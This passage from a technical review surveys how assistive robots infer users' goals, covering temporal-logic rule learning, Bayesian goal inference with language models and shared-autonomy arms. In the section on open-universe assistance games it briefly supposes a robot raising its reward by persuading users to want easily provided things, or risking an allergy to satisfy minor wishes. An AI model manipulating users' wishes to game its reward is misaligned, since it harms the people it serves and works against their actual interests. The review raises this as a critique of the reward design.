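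The robot didn't need all 25 formulas, though. With δ = 0.3 it kept three and must have dropped the true formula, which ranked fourth. It still succeeded in 99.9% of simulated runs, presumably because the three formulas together contained the missing rule. When hypotheses overlap this much, keeping a few of the most likely ones can be enough, even if the true one isn't among them.

Keeping every formula also makes the robot less flexible. The task allows 6,720 correct orders, but the minimum-regret robot used at most 1,962 of them because it also followed rules that appeared only in unlikely formulas. The two chance-constrained robots used more than twice as many. This flexibility helps when some orders are blocked. On the real arm, when one object was hidden from view, the robot placed the others first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear. An unnecessary rule that the hidden object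 must come first would have halted the whole task.

The study covers one belief about one task, and Shah and colleagues chose that belief because it was uncertain. With more informative demonstrations, the most likely formula might have been the true one, and using it alone would have worked as well as using the full belief.

### Letting the teacher judge an attempt

A teacher can help the robot discard unnecessary rules. In Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot performs a task in the way whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half, and the teacher says whether the attempt was acceptable.

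The paper uses the same probabilities as before, where W1 is placing the plate and W2 is placing the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl would teach the robot nothing, because both formulas allow it. Placing the bowl alone has a 0.7 probability of being acceptable, so the robot does that. If the teacher accepts it, the plate is unnecessary, and if not, the plate must come first. The teacher doesn't need to know logic, but has to watch the robot set a whole table to answer one question.

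In simulations, the robot began with two demonstrations and then received one to six further examples. These were either attempts it was unsure about, judged by the teacher, random attempts, also judged by the teacher, or more demonstrations. The attempts it was unsure about produced beliefs closest to the true formula. Further demonstrations made the robot equally confident but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, similar demonstrations reinforced rules that were too strict. Low entropy is therefore an unreliable sign of accuracy when the demonstrator always does the task the same way.

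In another experiment, 27 people taught a real arm to set a table with five objects, 15 in person and 12 over a video link. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three attempts. The robot then set the table three times using the minimum-regret criterion, and it made no mistakes for any participant. Yet its most likely formula was the true one for only 16 of the 27, and for only two of the six who taught a version in which some objects were optional. This suggests that the other formulas in its belief were useful. However, a formula that is wrong only because it is too strict also leads to a correct table, and the experiment did not test the robot with its most likely formula alone for comparison.

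*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes a similar approach. The teacher labels sequences as acceptable or not and also answers questions in plain language. A study with human users is still future work, so the results from the 27 participants remain important evidence that ordinary people can teach rules this way. Tolerance for wrong labels and larger formulas are also left for future work.

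### Back to a single formula

Other recent methods aim for a single formula. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for faulty or missing sensor readings. They consider slightly altered versions of each recorded demonstration and look for the smallest formula that fits at least one version of each. This accounts for uncertainty about what happened during the demonstration, but the result is still a point estimate of the rule. Similarly, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes planners that satisfy a formula while keeping a probability distribution over the robot's position. These planners can still follow the wrong rule, because the distribution covers only position.

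A user can also state the rule in words and have software translate it into a formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that does this and then plans robot behaviour that satisfies the formula. The behaviour is guaranteed to follow the user's rule only if the translation is correct, the words are linked to the right objects, and the robot's actions are modelled accurately. A person can check the translation against what the user meant.

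Ordinary instructions can often be translated into more than one formula. If a user says "Put out the bowl and the spoon after the plate", the spoon must come after the plate, but the bowl might not have to. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that a translator that ignores such ambiguity can produce a formula that misses the requirement, and proposes a method that accounts for it. One missing ordering rule spoiled half the attempts in the dinner-table study, so it seems worth keeping the alternative translations at least until the user has confirmed one.

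### People whose plans go wrong

Temporal-logic formulas describe what the robot should do but not how a user and a robot might divide the work. To divide it, the robot has to infer the user's plan as well as their goal, and the plan may be flawed. A Boltzmann-rational user sometimes makes a poor choice at random, but real users also fail because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Users who fail for this reason are often the ones who most need help.

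*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks ahead for a limited time, acts on the partial plan, then plans again. Its method, sequential inverse plan search, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The method extends a plan only when the person has acted past its end, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what the person did.

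In one puzzle, a player has to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The player uses the first key on a door that leads towards the blue gem, without noticing that a second key is needed, and gets stuck. The method still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because someone who hadn't planned far enough ahead would make this mistake. In another puzzle, the player turns back to fetch a forgotten key. The method then switches to the right gem, but a Boltzmann model treats the retreat as noise and keeps favouring the wrong one.

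In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal at intervals along ten such paths. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of sequential inverse plan search and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model, even though the Boltzmann model received each complete path in advance. Sequential inverse plan search was also much faster than computing the best actions for every situation beforehand. In the gem puzzles, it took about 3 seconds to start, while a standard method for computing those actions had not found a solution after 55 minutes. It handled between 3 and 20 goals, all listed in advance. A follow-up, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), describes a method that generates possible goals as the player acts. In a game where players spell words with lettered blocks, it proposes "pink" after a player places "i" on "n".

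### Combining actions with an ambiguous instruction

CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extends this approach to a person who also speaks. It assumes that the person has worked out a joint plan for both themselves and the robot, follows their own part, and occasionally mentions some of the plan aloud. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the likelihoods of the person's actions and words.

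For example, a user in a kitchen could be making a salad, soup or a sandwich, all equally probable. The user fetches lettuce and says, "Can you pass me the bowl?"

| Goal | Probability of fetching lettuce | Probability of the request | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.82 |
| Soup | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Sandwich | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

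The robot can't tell salad from sandwich by the lettuce alone, or salad from soup by the request alone, but together they make salad by far the most probable goal. If the kitchen has a large salad bowl and a small soup bowl, the robot can also infer that "the bowl" probably means the large one.

The probability of a request comes from a short simulation. CLIPS runs the joint plan forward and picks out the actions people are likely to mention, such as handing over a key. It combines a few of these into a formal command, and a language model gives the probability that someone with that command in mind would say the observed sentence. Because several commands could lead to the same sentence, CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

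P(sentence | plan) = Σ_c P(sentence | c) × P(c | plan)

where c runs over the commands. The language model never has to guess the goal or choose an action. It only judges how well a sentence expresses a command.

Like Javdani and colleagues' robot, CLIPS doesn't use its own actions as evidence about the user's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that hadn't moved yet could treat its own inaction as part of the joint plan and infer that the user wants something that requires no help.

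CLIPS chooses its actions by hindsight optimization, averaging over the inferred goals and plans. One puzzle has two red doors, and the user asks the robot to unlock one. The first door leads only to the blue gem, which is the more probable goal. The second leads to both the blue and green gems, so CLIPS opens that one.

### How much each kind of evidence helped

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles with four goals each and 25 simulated household tasks with 6 to 12 goals, such as laying the table for an unknown number of people. They compared it with versions that ignored either the actions or the instruction, and with an assistant that took the instruction literally. In the results table, precision is the share of the robot's help that was right, and plan lengths are relative to those of CLIPS.

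| Assistant | Probability given to the true goal (puzzles) | Precision (puzzles) | Plan length (puzzles) | Plan length (household) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | none | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.48 |

One hundred people also judged the puzzles. The help CLIPS gave correlated with their average recommendations at 0.96. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images, did worse than every version of CLIPS, but it often misread the map, and its result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

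In these tests, the assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the user had spoken. When they kept updating, the precision of the actions-only version on the puzzles rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans went from 68% longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15% longer. An instruction is therefore most valuable early on, before the user has done much. In the household tasks, the actions-only version had slightly shorter plans on average than CLIPS when both kept updating, because in one task CLIPS and the simulated user got stuck reacting to each other.

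Averaging over goals was both safer and faster than pursuing one drawn at random. Plans with random draws were 9% longer in the puzzles and 22% longer in the household tasks. The researchers didn't test an assistant that always pursued the most likely goal, so CLIPS provides weaker evidence against point estimates than the dinner-table study does.

### The price of structure

Both approaches depend on symbols that a designer must supply. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot already has every relevant statement, such as "the bowl is in place", and can check whether each one is true. CLIPS needs a formal description of every object and action. Its designers also chose which actions people would mention and, for the household tasks, worked out a formula by hand for estimating the remaining cost. If the designer supplies no symbol for temperature, neither system can represent a user's wish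 for warm plates.

The amount of computation also grows quickly. The 25 dinner-table formulas had 3,025 stages of progress and the table had 256 possible states, so the robot had to learn what to do in 774,400 situations. In the worst case, the number of stages grows exponentially with the number of formulas. In simulated tests of the 2018 method, inferring a belief over formulas took 10 to 90 minutes. CLIPS evaluates every goal and every command in turn, which its designers acknowledge will not work for much larger sets.

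BALI, the cooking system by Ghose and colleagues, avoids some of this work. It searches over alternating actions by the person and the robot, as a joint planner does, but a language model proposes the dishes and scores how well each action suits them. The designers still had to write a formal list of actions, and in the trials with a real robot, participants had to say aloud what they were doing because the system couldn't recognise their actions.

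Ghose and colleagues also measured how much hand-built knowledge helped. They gave some versions of BALI a list of the 30 recipes the simulated cooks could be making. They also gave one of these versions many different ways to make each recipe. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps per meal with the smaller of their two language models.

| What the robot has in advance | Without questions | With questions |
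|---|---|---|
| No recipes | 4.90 | 4.10 |
| The 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| The recipes and many ways to make each | 0.12 | 0 |

Having the recipes reduced unnecessary steps far more than asking questions did. But the version with the most knowledge also needed a goal classifier trained on 300,000 example sequences, and the simulated cooks made only what was on the list.

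## Goals expressed in open-ended language

Real users, unlike BALI's simulated cooks, want things that nobody thought to list. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who sends a robot for cake ingredients and may need gluten-free flour or strawberries. The user may not have worked out the details yet. In an example from later work by Ma and colleagues, a user starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds only after a question that it must be dairy-free.

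Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that isn't in the hypothesis set, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. A robot that interprets open-ended language therefore has to propose hypotheses as well as weigh them against one another. A language model can do both, though not necessarily equally well. Ma and colleagues point to evidence that language models often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and then fail to recover from them.

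### What would a person with this goal say?

Ma and colleagues call their method GOOD, for "goals from open-ended dialogue". In the first version, the program tells a language model to role-play a person with one of the candidate goals. It then scores what the user actually said by adding up the log probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence. It repeats this for every candidate goal. The result serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the designer doesn't have to write a cost function or choose a value for beta.

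In one of their examples, the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user says, "I'd like something sweet." The table adds a second sentence and a third candidate, and its probabilities are invented. They are tiny because people can phrase the same wish in many ways, but only their ratios matter.

| The model role-plays someone who | Probability of "I'd like something sweet" | Share of the total | Probability of "I'd like something refreshing" | Share of the total |
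|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants cocoa | 0.0040 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| wants noodles | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| has no stated goal | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.0010 | 0.71 |

If the goals start out equally probable, each goal's share is its probability after one sentence from the user. Ma and colleagues call this share the likelihood. Strictly, likelihoods should sum to one over everything the user might say, whereas these shares sum to one over the goals. This doesn't change the resulting probabilities, because the divisor is the same for every goal and cancels out.

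A more serious problem is that the printed algorithm doesn't pass the belief from one turn to the next. The language model scores only the new sentence, with the earlier conversation as context. If the user said "no dairy" two turns ago and now says "a big one, please", the new sentence fits a vegan cake and a buttery one equally well. The buttery cake remains a candidate unless a language model removes it in a separate step that filters out unsuitable goals. Carrying the belief forward would fix this, but a newly proposed goal has no earlier probability, so the program would have to score it on the whole conversation so far.

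### The "unspecified goal"

The last row of the table, which Ma and colleagues call the "unspecified goal", determines when GOOD searches for new hypotheses. If a person with no stated goal is more likely to have said the user's words than a person with any of the listed goals, the list is probably incomplete. The program then prompts a language model for more goals and scores the sentence again. In the table, "something refreshing" triggers a search, but "something sweet" doesn't. If the unspecified goal still ranks first after the search, the robot does nothing. Otherwise, it gives the few most likely goals to a planner, which can choose actions that help with several of them.

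This saves calls to a language model, which are slow and expensive, but it detects only some missing goals, because a listed goal only has to do better than no goal at all. If the user who asked for something sweet wants pancakes, cocoa still gets 0.77 and the program never looks for pancakes.

Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring by itself, on multiple-choice questions with five answers each. A language model rephrased every answer in four ways to make 20 candidate goals, and the program scored the words of the right answer under each goal. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, the top goal was a rephrasing of the right answer in 94.4% of cases, or 93.2% when the list also included the unspecified goal. A larger model from the same family did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%. The test was fairly easy because the program only had to recognise a paraphrase, which is simpler than inferring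 from "it's freezing in here" that someone wants cocoa.

The scoring also requires access to the probability a model assigns to a sentence it didn't generate, which limited Ma and colleagues to open models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that these probabilities often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length. REVOIR uses a language model's ratings instead.

### Mixed results for the first version

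Ma and colleagues tested the whole system with a language model playing each user from a written profile. There were ten users of a text-based grocery shop and five of a simulated household robot. They compared GOOD with a version that kept the list of goals but asked a language model which was most likely, and a version that kept no goals and planned directly from the conversation. A language model then rated how well each final basket, or the robot's actions, suited the user's profile, rating each result 20 times. Thirteen people also rated the baskets, and 19 rated the robot's actions.

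Human raters and the language model both rated GOOD higher than the version without likelihoods in both settings. GOOD scored significantly higher than the version without goals only in the shopping setting, and only in the language model's ratings. A planner that reads the conversation may therefore not need an explicit list of goals.

It is also unclear whether better probabilities explain the full system's advantage over the reduced version, which asked only for the most likely goal. The full system gave its planner several goals and their likelihoods, while the reduced version gave it one goal. Giving the planner several goals may have helped as much as weighing them well. Each profile also had only one run.

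### A game with no fixed list of goals

In their later paper, Ma and colleagues extend the theory of assistance games to such conversations. In the basic assistance game, a single fixed parameter describes what the human wants. An open-universe assistance game replaces that parameter with a set of preferences that can gain, lose or change members at every step. The game's state includes both the state of the world and the current set of preferences, and the rule for what happens next describes how both change. The term "open-universe" comes from models in which a robot doesn't know in advance how many objects exist, such as how many items a shop stocks.

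Ma and colleagues focus on preferences that are goals, each defined by the outcomes that satisfy it. The reward is the number of current goals that are satisfied. When the user adds "no dairy", the set of current goals grows by one, and once the flour is in the basket, the goal of buying flour is removed.

Counting satisfied goals gives avoiding nuts the same weight as using a favourite brand of vanilla. A robot that maximised the count would put almonds in an allergic user's cake if that let it satisfy two minor wishes. It could also raise its score by persuading the user to want more things that are easy to provide, because what the robot says can change the set of goals. The framework allows other reward functions, and a real assistant would probably need one.

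Exact solutions are infeasible because the possible goals include anything a person can put into words. Ma and colleagues present GOOD as a practical approximation and don't claim that it is optimal.

### Ranking goals in pairs

The later version of GOOD works with lists of goals, such as alternative shopping lists of up to eight entries. This is an improvement because a user can want a cake that is vanilla, serves twelve and contains no dairy. If each of these wishes were a separate hypothesis, making one more probable would make the others less probable, although all three are true.

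The program no longer needs the probability of a sentence. It picks 30% of the possible pairs of lists and prompts a language model to choose the list in each pair that better represents what the user wants. It adds two points to the chosen list's win score and two to the other list's loss score. If the model rates both lists equally likely, the program adds one point to each win score, and if it rates them equally unlikely, the program adds one point to each loss score.

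To turn the scores into a measure of confidence, Ma and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With α equal to the win score plus 1 and β equal to the loss score plus 1, its mean and variance are

mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1)).

The program treats a list as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A list that wins its first two comparisons has α = 5 and β = 1, so its mean is 0.83, just below the threshold. A third win raises the mean to 0.875 and lowers the variance to 0.012, so the list qualifies. A list that loses one comparison needs eight wins to qualify.

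These numbers measure how often a list wins its comparisons, not how probable it is, although they resemble a belief. Suppose the three breakfast drinks have probabilities of 0.40 for tea, 0.35 for coffee and 0.25 for juice, and the language model always picks the more probable drink. After three comparisons of each pair, tea has won all six of its comparisons and has a mean of 0.93, while coffee has 0.50 and juice 0.07. The means add up to 1.5 rather than 1, and the program treats tea as certain although the user probably wants something else. Tea would also score 0.93 if its probability were 0.98.

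The means would contain more information if the model picked tea over coffee only 53% of the time, in proportion to their probabilities. Letting the model rate two lists as equally likely also helps a little. But each comparison reduces the variance even if the user has said nothing new, so low variance mainly shows that the model's answers have been consistent. The scores are a reasonable way to find the best candidate, but the robot can't use them to work out that boiling water is better than making tea, because that calculation needs the probabilities.

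### The right goal has to be on the list

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, again with four rephrasings of each of five answers. Comparing pairs found the right answer every time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely goal found it in 59% or 63% of cases, depending on the model, and asking for a probability distribution found it in 61% or 56%.

In a second test, a language model proposed ten goals from the question alone, so the right answer might not be among them. Comparing pairs now scored 33%, and asking for a goal or a distribution scored between 27% and 34%, depending on the method. A model that answered directly, without a list of goals, scored 37%.

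The contrast shows that proposing goals was the bottleneck, because the best method for weighing hypotheses lost its whole advantage once a language model had to supply the hypotheses. However, the test questions had objectively right answers, and a person's wishes may be easier or harder to guess. A user can also say that something is missing, which is feedback that a test question can't provide.

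### Language models as users and judges

Ma and colleagues' main experiments covered shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. They compared GOOD with planners that were given either the full conversation or a summary of it. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat these planners on the final result. Language models played the users and scored the results.

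People rated some of the same results to check these scores. The table gives their average ratings for the shopping baskets and the household robot's actions, as percentages of the maximum.

| Method | Baskets, human raters | Baskets, language model | Robot, human raters | Robot, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goals | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, asking for the most likely list | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
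| GOOD, comparing pairs | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |

Ma and colleagues report that the language model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.99 for the baskets and 0.85 for the robot. These figures can be reproduced from just three pairs of averages in each domain, which is too few to establish much. For the robot, the language model rated comparing pairs 28 points above asking for the most likely list, while people's ratings of the two methods differed by less than 2 points. A language model's score is therefore weak evidence about which method of weighing is better.

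The human ratings showed the reverse of the first version's pattern. Explicit goals now helped, but the way the program weighed them made almost no difference. This was so even though the version that asked for the most likely list gave the planner only that list, while the other supplied every list it considered certain and showed which ones were still doubtful. However, a wrong guess rarely does much harm in these tasks, because a shopping robot can take an unwanted item out of the basket.

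The scoring was lenient even about dangerous errors. For a shopper with a nut allergy, avoiding forbidden items accounted for 30% of the main score, and including one reduced that part from 10 to 3. A basket with everything the shopper needed plus a bag of peanuts would score 8 out of 10 after rounding. A robot that tracked a small probability of an allergy would gain little under this rule.

The simulated users also had fixed profiles and were instructed not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The tests therefore measure how well GOOD uncovers fixed preferences, but not how well it follows a user who changes their mind, which is the case that open-universe games were meant to cover. Simulated users may also be easier to understand than real ones, since one language model is interpreting sentences that another wrote.

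Explicit goals take more computation because each turn needs additional calls to a language model and GOOD's conversations were usually longer. Comparing pairs takes many more calls as the number of candidate lists grows. Ten lists make 45 possible pairs, so comparing 30% of them takes about 14 calls per turn. Twenty lists make 190 pairs, which raises that to 57 calls.

Training can move much of this work out of the conversation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model that observes a person's actions and writes down several possible goals, each with a probability, in a single pass. The reward in training is

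Σ q_i × log(p_i) − Σ q_i × log(q_i)

where q_i is the probability the model gives to goal i, and p_i is the goal's prior probability times the likelihood of the observed actions. Nobody has to label the true goals. If two goals have values of p of 0.3 and 0.1, the first sum alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on the first goal, which is a point estimate. With the second sum included, the best answer is 0.75 and 0.25, the same belief as Bayes' rule gives. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than systems that combined a language model with explicit Bayesian inference.

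### Proposing goals for a robot arm

Fu and colleagues apply the division between proposing and weighing goals to a joystick-driven arm. A language model proposes what the user might want to do next, and the user's steering determines how much weight each proposal gets. Earlier shared-autonomy methods are a special case in which goals are proposed only once, at the start.

The language model receives a written description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected. Many parallel calls each propose one goal, in the form of an action and an object, such as "open the oven". The program groups proposals that mean the same thing and goes through them one by one until it has seen enough. To decide when that is, it estimates coverage, the probability that the next proposal would repeat an earlier one:

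coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals so far).

It stops when coverage reaches 0.95, then drops the goals that came up only once. Each remaining goal's initial weight is its share of the remaining proposals.

Suppose the hand is holding a sponge and the program has gone through 20 proposals. Eleven are to clean the plate, six to put the sponge in the sink, two to wipe the table and one to put the sponge in the microwave. Coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the program stops. It drops the microwave proposal, which leaves 19, so the plate starts with a weight of 11/19 = 0.58, the sink with 0.32 and the table with 0.11.

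This rule sensibly makes the list longer when the language model's proposals vary more. But coverage measures how completely the program has sampled the goals the model would propose, not how likely the list is to include the user's goal. A user may want to disinfect the sponge in the microwave, an unusual but reasonable goal that the rule removes. Taken literally, the rule would also stop after two matching proposals, leaving only one goal on the list.

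### Weighing goals by steering

For each goal, the program calculates the movement the robot would make to help with it. It compares this movement with the user's input, averaged over one second, by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The likelihood of the input is proportional to exp(beta × cosine), the Boltzmann form, and the program then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights.

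As one precaution against overconfidence, no goal's weight may exceed 0.95. This lets the robot switch goals quickly, as Jain and Argall's switching rule does. Suppose two goals lie in opposite directions, beta is 1, and the first goal has reached the cap, so its odds are 19 to 1. One update toward the second goal divides those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, which lowers the first goal's probability to 0.72. A second update lowers it to 0.26.

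The other precaution deals with missing goals. If the user's input has a negative cosine with the movement for every listed goal, the robot stops helping and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. This resembles GOOD's unspecified goal, and it can similarly miss an unlisted goal that is close to a listed one. For example, steering towards an unlisted microwave looks like steering towards the sink next to it.

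The robot helps only when one goal has a weight above 0.8, and only with that goal. Even then, its movement makes up just 10% of the command, and the user alone opens and closes the hand. In the sponge example, it would give no help at first. The system therefore keeps a belief but acts much like a predict-then-act robot, although its share of control is so small that a wrong guess does little harm. The belief determines when the robot helps and when it gives control back, and the history of selected goals guides the search for new ones.

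A language model writes a short program for each goal that controls the robot's movements. If the user has to correct the robot, the language model uses the recorded movement to improve the program for next time.

### Casper and SAPS

Fu and colleagues compared their system with two recent alternatives and with direct joystick control. One alternative was Casper, which Liu, Shah and colleagues designed for a two-armed robot on wheels (*CASPER*, 2025). A vision-language model lists possible goals from the camera image, and several parallel calls to a second model each pick one. If enough calls agree, Casper asks the user to confirm the goal and then completes the step by itself. Otherwise it keeps watching without prompting the user. Agreement among the calls serves as a measure of confidence, and Casper made more wrong predictions without this check.

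In Liu and colleagues' study, 13 able-bodied people completed 88.9% of tasks with Casper, 76.4% by steering alone, and 45.0% with a Bayesian method that inferred the goal from the hand's distance to each object. The Bayesian method's poor result seems to come from the evidence it used rather than from keeping a belief over goals. When users moved a jar of pasta, for example, the distance-based methods could infer that the goal was to pour it into a box of sweetener because the hand had come closer to the box. A prior that favoured pans for pasta, which is the kind of common sense Casper got from its language model, might have prevented this.

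The other alternative, *SAPS*, infers no goal and blends the user's steering with the movements of a pretrained model. Its 14-person study compared three ways to divide control. On a real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials and users alone in 34.5%. Giving users full control whenever they touched the controls raised the success rate to 77.4%. In simulation, the best rule gave the model more control when its movement agreed with the user's, and it succeeded in 75.0% of trials. An equal blend succeeded in 44.0%, no better than users steering alone, probably because one task required users to keep pushing against the model. In a separate case study, a person with quadriplegia succeeded at least as often with SAPS as without it and finished faster.

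### The 12-person comparison

In Fu and colleagues' study, twelve people from a university campus, with an average age of 22, used each of the four methods to do household tasks at a table in three scenes. For the first two scenes, Casper and the particle-filter system started with programs for the relevant tasks, and SAPS had ten extra demonstrations per task. The third scene was new to all three systems. Participants told SAPS their goal out loud, an advantage the particle-filter system didn't have.

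In the first two scenes, participants succeeded more often and finished sooner with the particle filter than with SAPS or Casper. The particle filter also inferred goals more accurately than Casper, which often proposed the wrong task and made users wait for a better guess. In the new scene, participants repeated the tasks three times with the particle filter. They did nearly everything themselves in the first round, but by the third they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with about 67% with SAPS.

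The particle filter made little difference to success or total time compared with direct steering, but it reduced the time participants spent operating the joystick, which matters for users who find steering tiring. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred it to the other methods, and one preferred direct steering. Eight ranked SAPS last, and some complained that it resisted their inputs.

SAPS did much better in its own study, where participants watched the real arm through a webcam and usually failed without help. Participants in Fu and colleagues' study sat next to the table, so they needed less help. Casper may also have been at a disadvantage in Fu and colleagues' study, because both it and the particle filter ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model. Casper's designers had used GPT-4o, which can read images.

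The study shows that the whole system works well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a belief. Casper commits to one goal, but it also waits for confirmation, takes over completely and doesn't learn from corrections. SAPS has no goals and gets its movements from a different kind of model. Any of these differences could explain the results. A direct test would keep the proposals and programs the same and change only what the robot does with the weights.

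One version of that test would need little extra computation, because the robot already works out a movement for every goal to update the weights. It could average these movements by weight, as the guidance-field system does, and start helping before any goal's weight reaches 0.8. With the sponge, it could move towards the side of the table where both the plate and the sink are. But it would have to average movements rather than costs, because these programs don't produce the cost-to-go that Javdani and colleagues' robot uses.

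## When the belief is wrong, and help that does without one

A robot that keeps a probability distribution over goals can still become almost certain of the wrong one. Suppose the user in the joystick example wants a pair of glasses that the robot's camera has missed. The glasses are to the left of both the mug and the pill bottle, so the user pushes left five times. With beta = 1, each push multiplies the odds of the mug against the bottle by exp(2), so after five pushes they are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. A robot that weighs both goals will now move almost exactly as if it had committed to the mug.

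Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other. Pushes to the left are much more likely if the user wants the mug than if they want the bottle, and that comparison alone sets the odds, even if such pushes are unlikely from someone who wants the mug.

### A hypothesis for everything else

One remedy is to add a hypothesis, "none of these", under which all three inputs are equally probable. GOOD's "unspecified goal" has a similar purpose. Suppose the mug, the bottle and "none of these" start with equal probabilities, and the user pushes only forward. A forward push has a probability of 0.245 if the goal is the mug or the bottle, and 0.333 under "none of these", so each push multiplies the odds of "none of these" against either object by 1.36.

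| What the user does | Mug | Bottle | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes forward ten times | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Pushes left five times | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Without the extra hypothesis, ten forward pushes would leave the mug and the bottle tied at 0.50, which would look like ordinary uncertainty between two objects. But the extra hypothesis catches only input that fits none of the listed goals, so it doesn't help in the second row, where the user wants the glasses and the robot is still 97% sure of the mug.

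It can also raise a false alarm. If the joystick has separate modes for forward and sideways movement, a user who wants the mug may well push forward ten times before switching modes. The list of goals is complete here, but the likelihood is wrong because it assumes that the user could have pushed left at any moment.

### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

A "none of these" hypothesis is the Boltzmann model with beta set to zero. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) also allow higher values of beta, which their robot infers together with the user's reward function. If one of the candidate reward functions explains the user's behaviour well, the belief concentrates on that candidate and a high beta. If none does, the belief spreads over all the candidates with a low beta.

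In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate reward functions combined efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. There were 19 combinations of weights for these three features, each with nine possible values of beta from 0.01 to 100. When the participants had to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high beta from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot's belief spread over all the candidates, with more probability on the lowest betas.

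A different starting position weakened this result. Some participants' movements away from their bodies now also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This is the same problem as the glasses beyond the mug. The opposite error occurred when participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot scored a movement highest if it lowered the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The robot identified the right feature when it used all twelve demonstrations together.

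The full calculation is too slow when a user pushes a moving arm to correct it. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate beta from how efficiently the push produced its effect:

beta = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the user's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so beta is high. A push meant to tilt the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have done that, so beta is low. The robot then reduces how much it learns from the push according to the probability that its features don't explain it.

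Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, tried this method and the standard one, which learns from every push. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movement was significantly closer to the desired one with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to keep the cup upright, even if it avoids unintended learning about the table.

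Bobu and colleagues point out that a low beta doesn't show whether the robot lacks the right reward function or has the wrong model of the user, as with the user who pushes forward in forward mode. They also note that a larger hypothesis set is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits, so the robot needs more varied input to detect that the right one is missing.

It's also unclear what the robot should do when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some assistive tasks, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it seems risky for an assistive arm, because some corrections that the robot can't explain are about things the designer forgot. A user who pushes a fork away from their face needs the arm to yield whether or not it has a feature for that.

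### Mistakes about how the user steers

Even with the right goal on the list, a wrong beta distorts the belief. Suppose the user's true beta is 0.2, perhaps because of a tremor, but the robot assumes 1. After one push to either side, the robot gives the object on that side a probability of 0.88, when the correct probability is 0.60. A robot that starts helping at 0.80, the threshold Fu and colleagues use, would start after one push and help toward the wrong object four times in ten.

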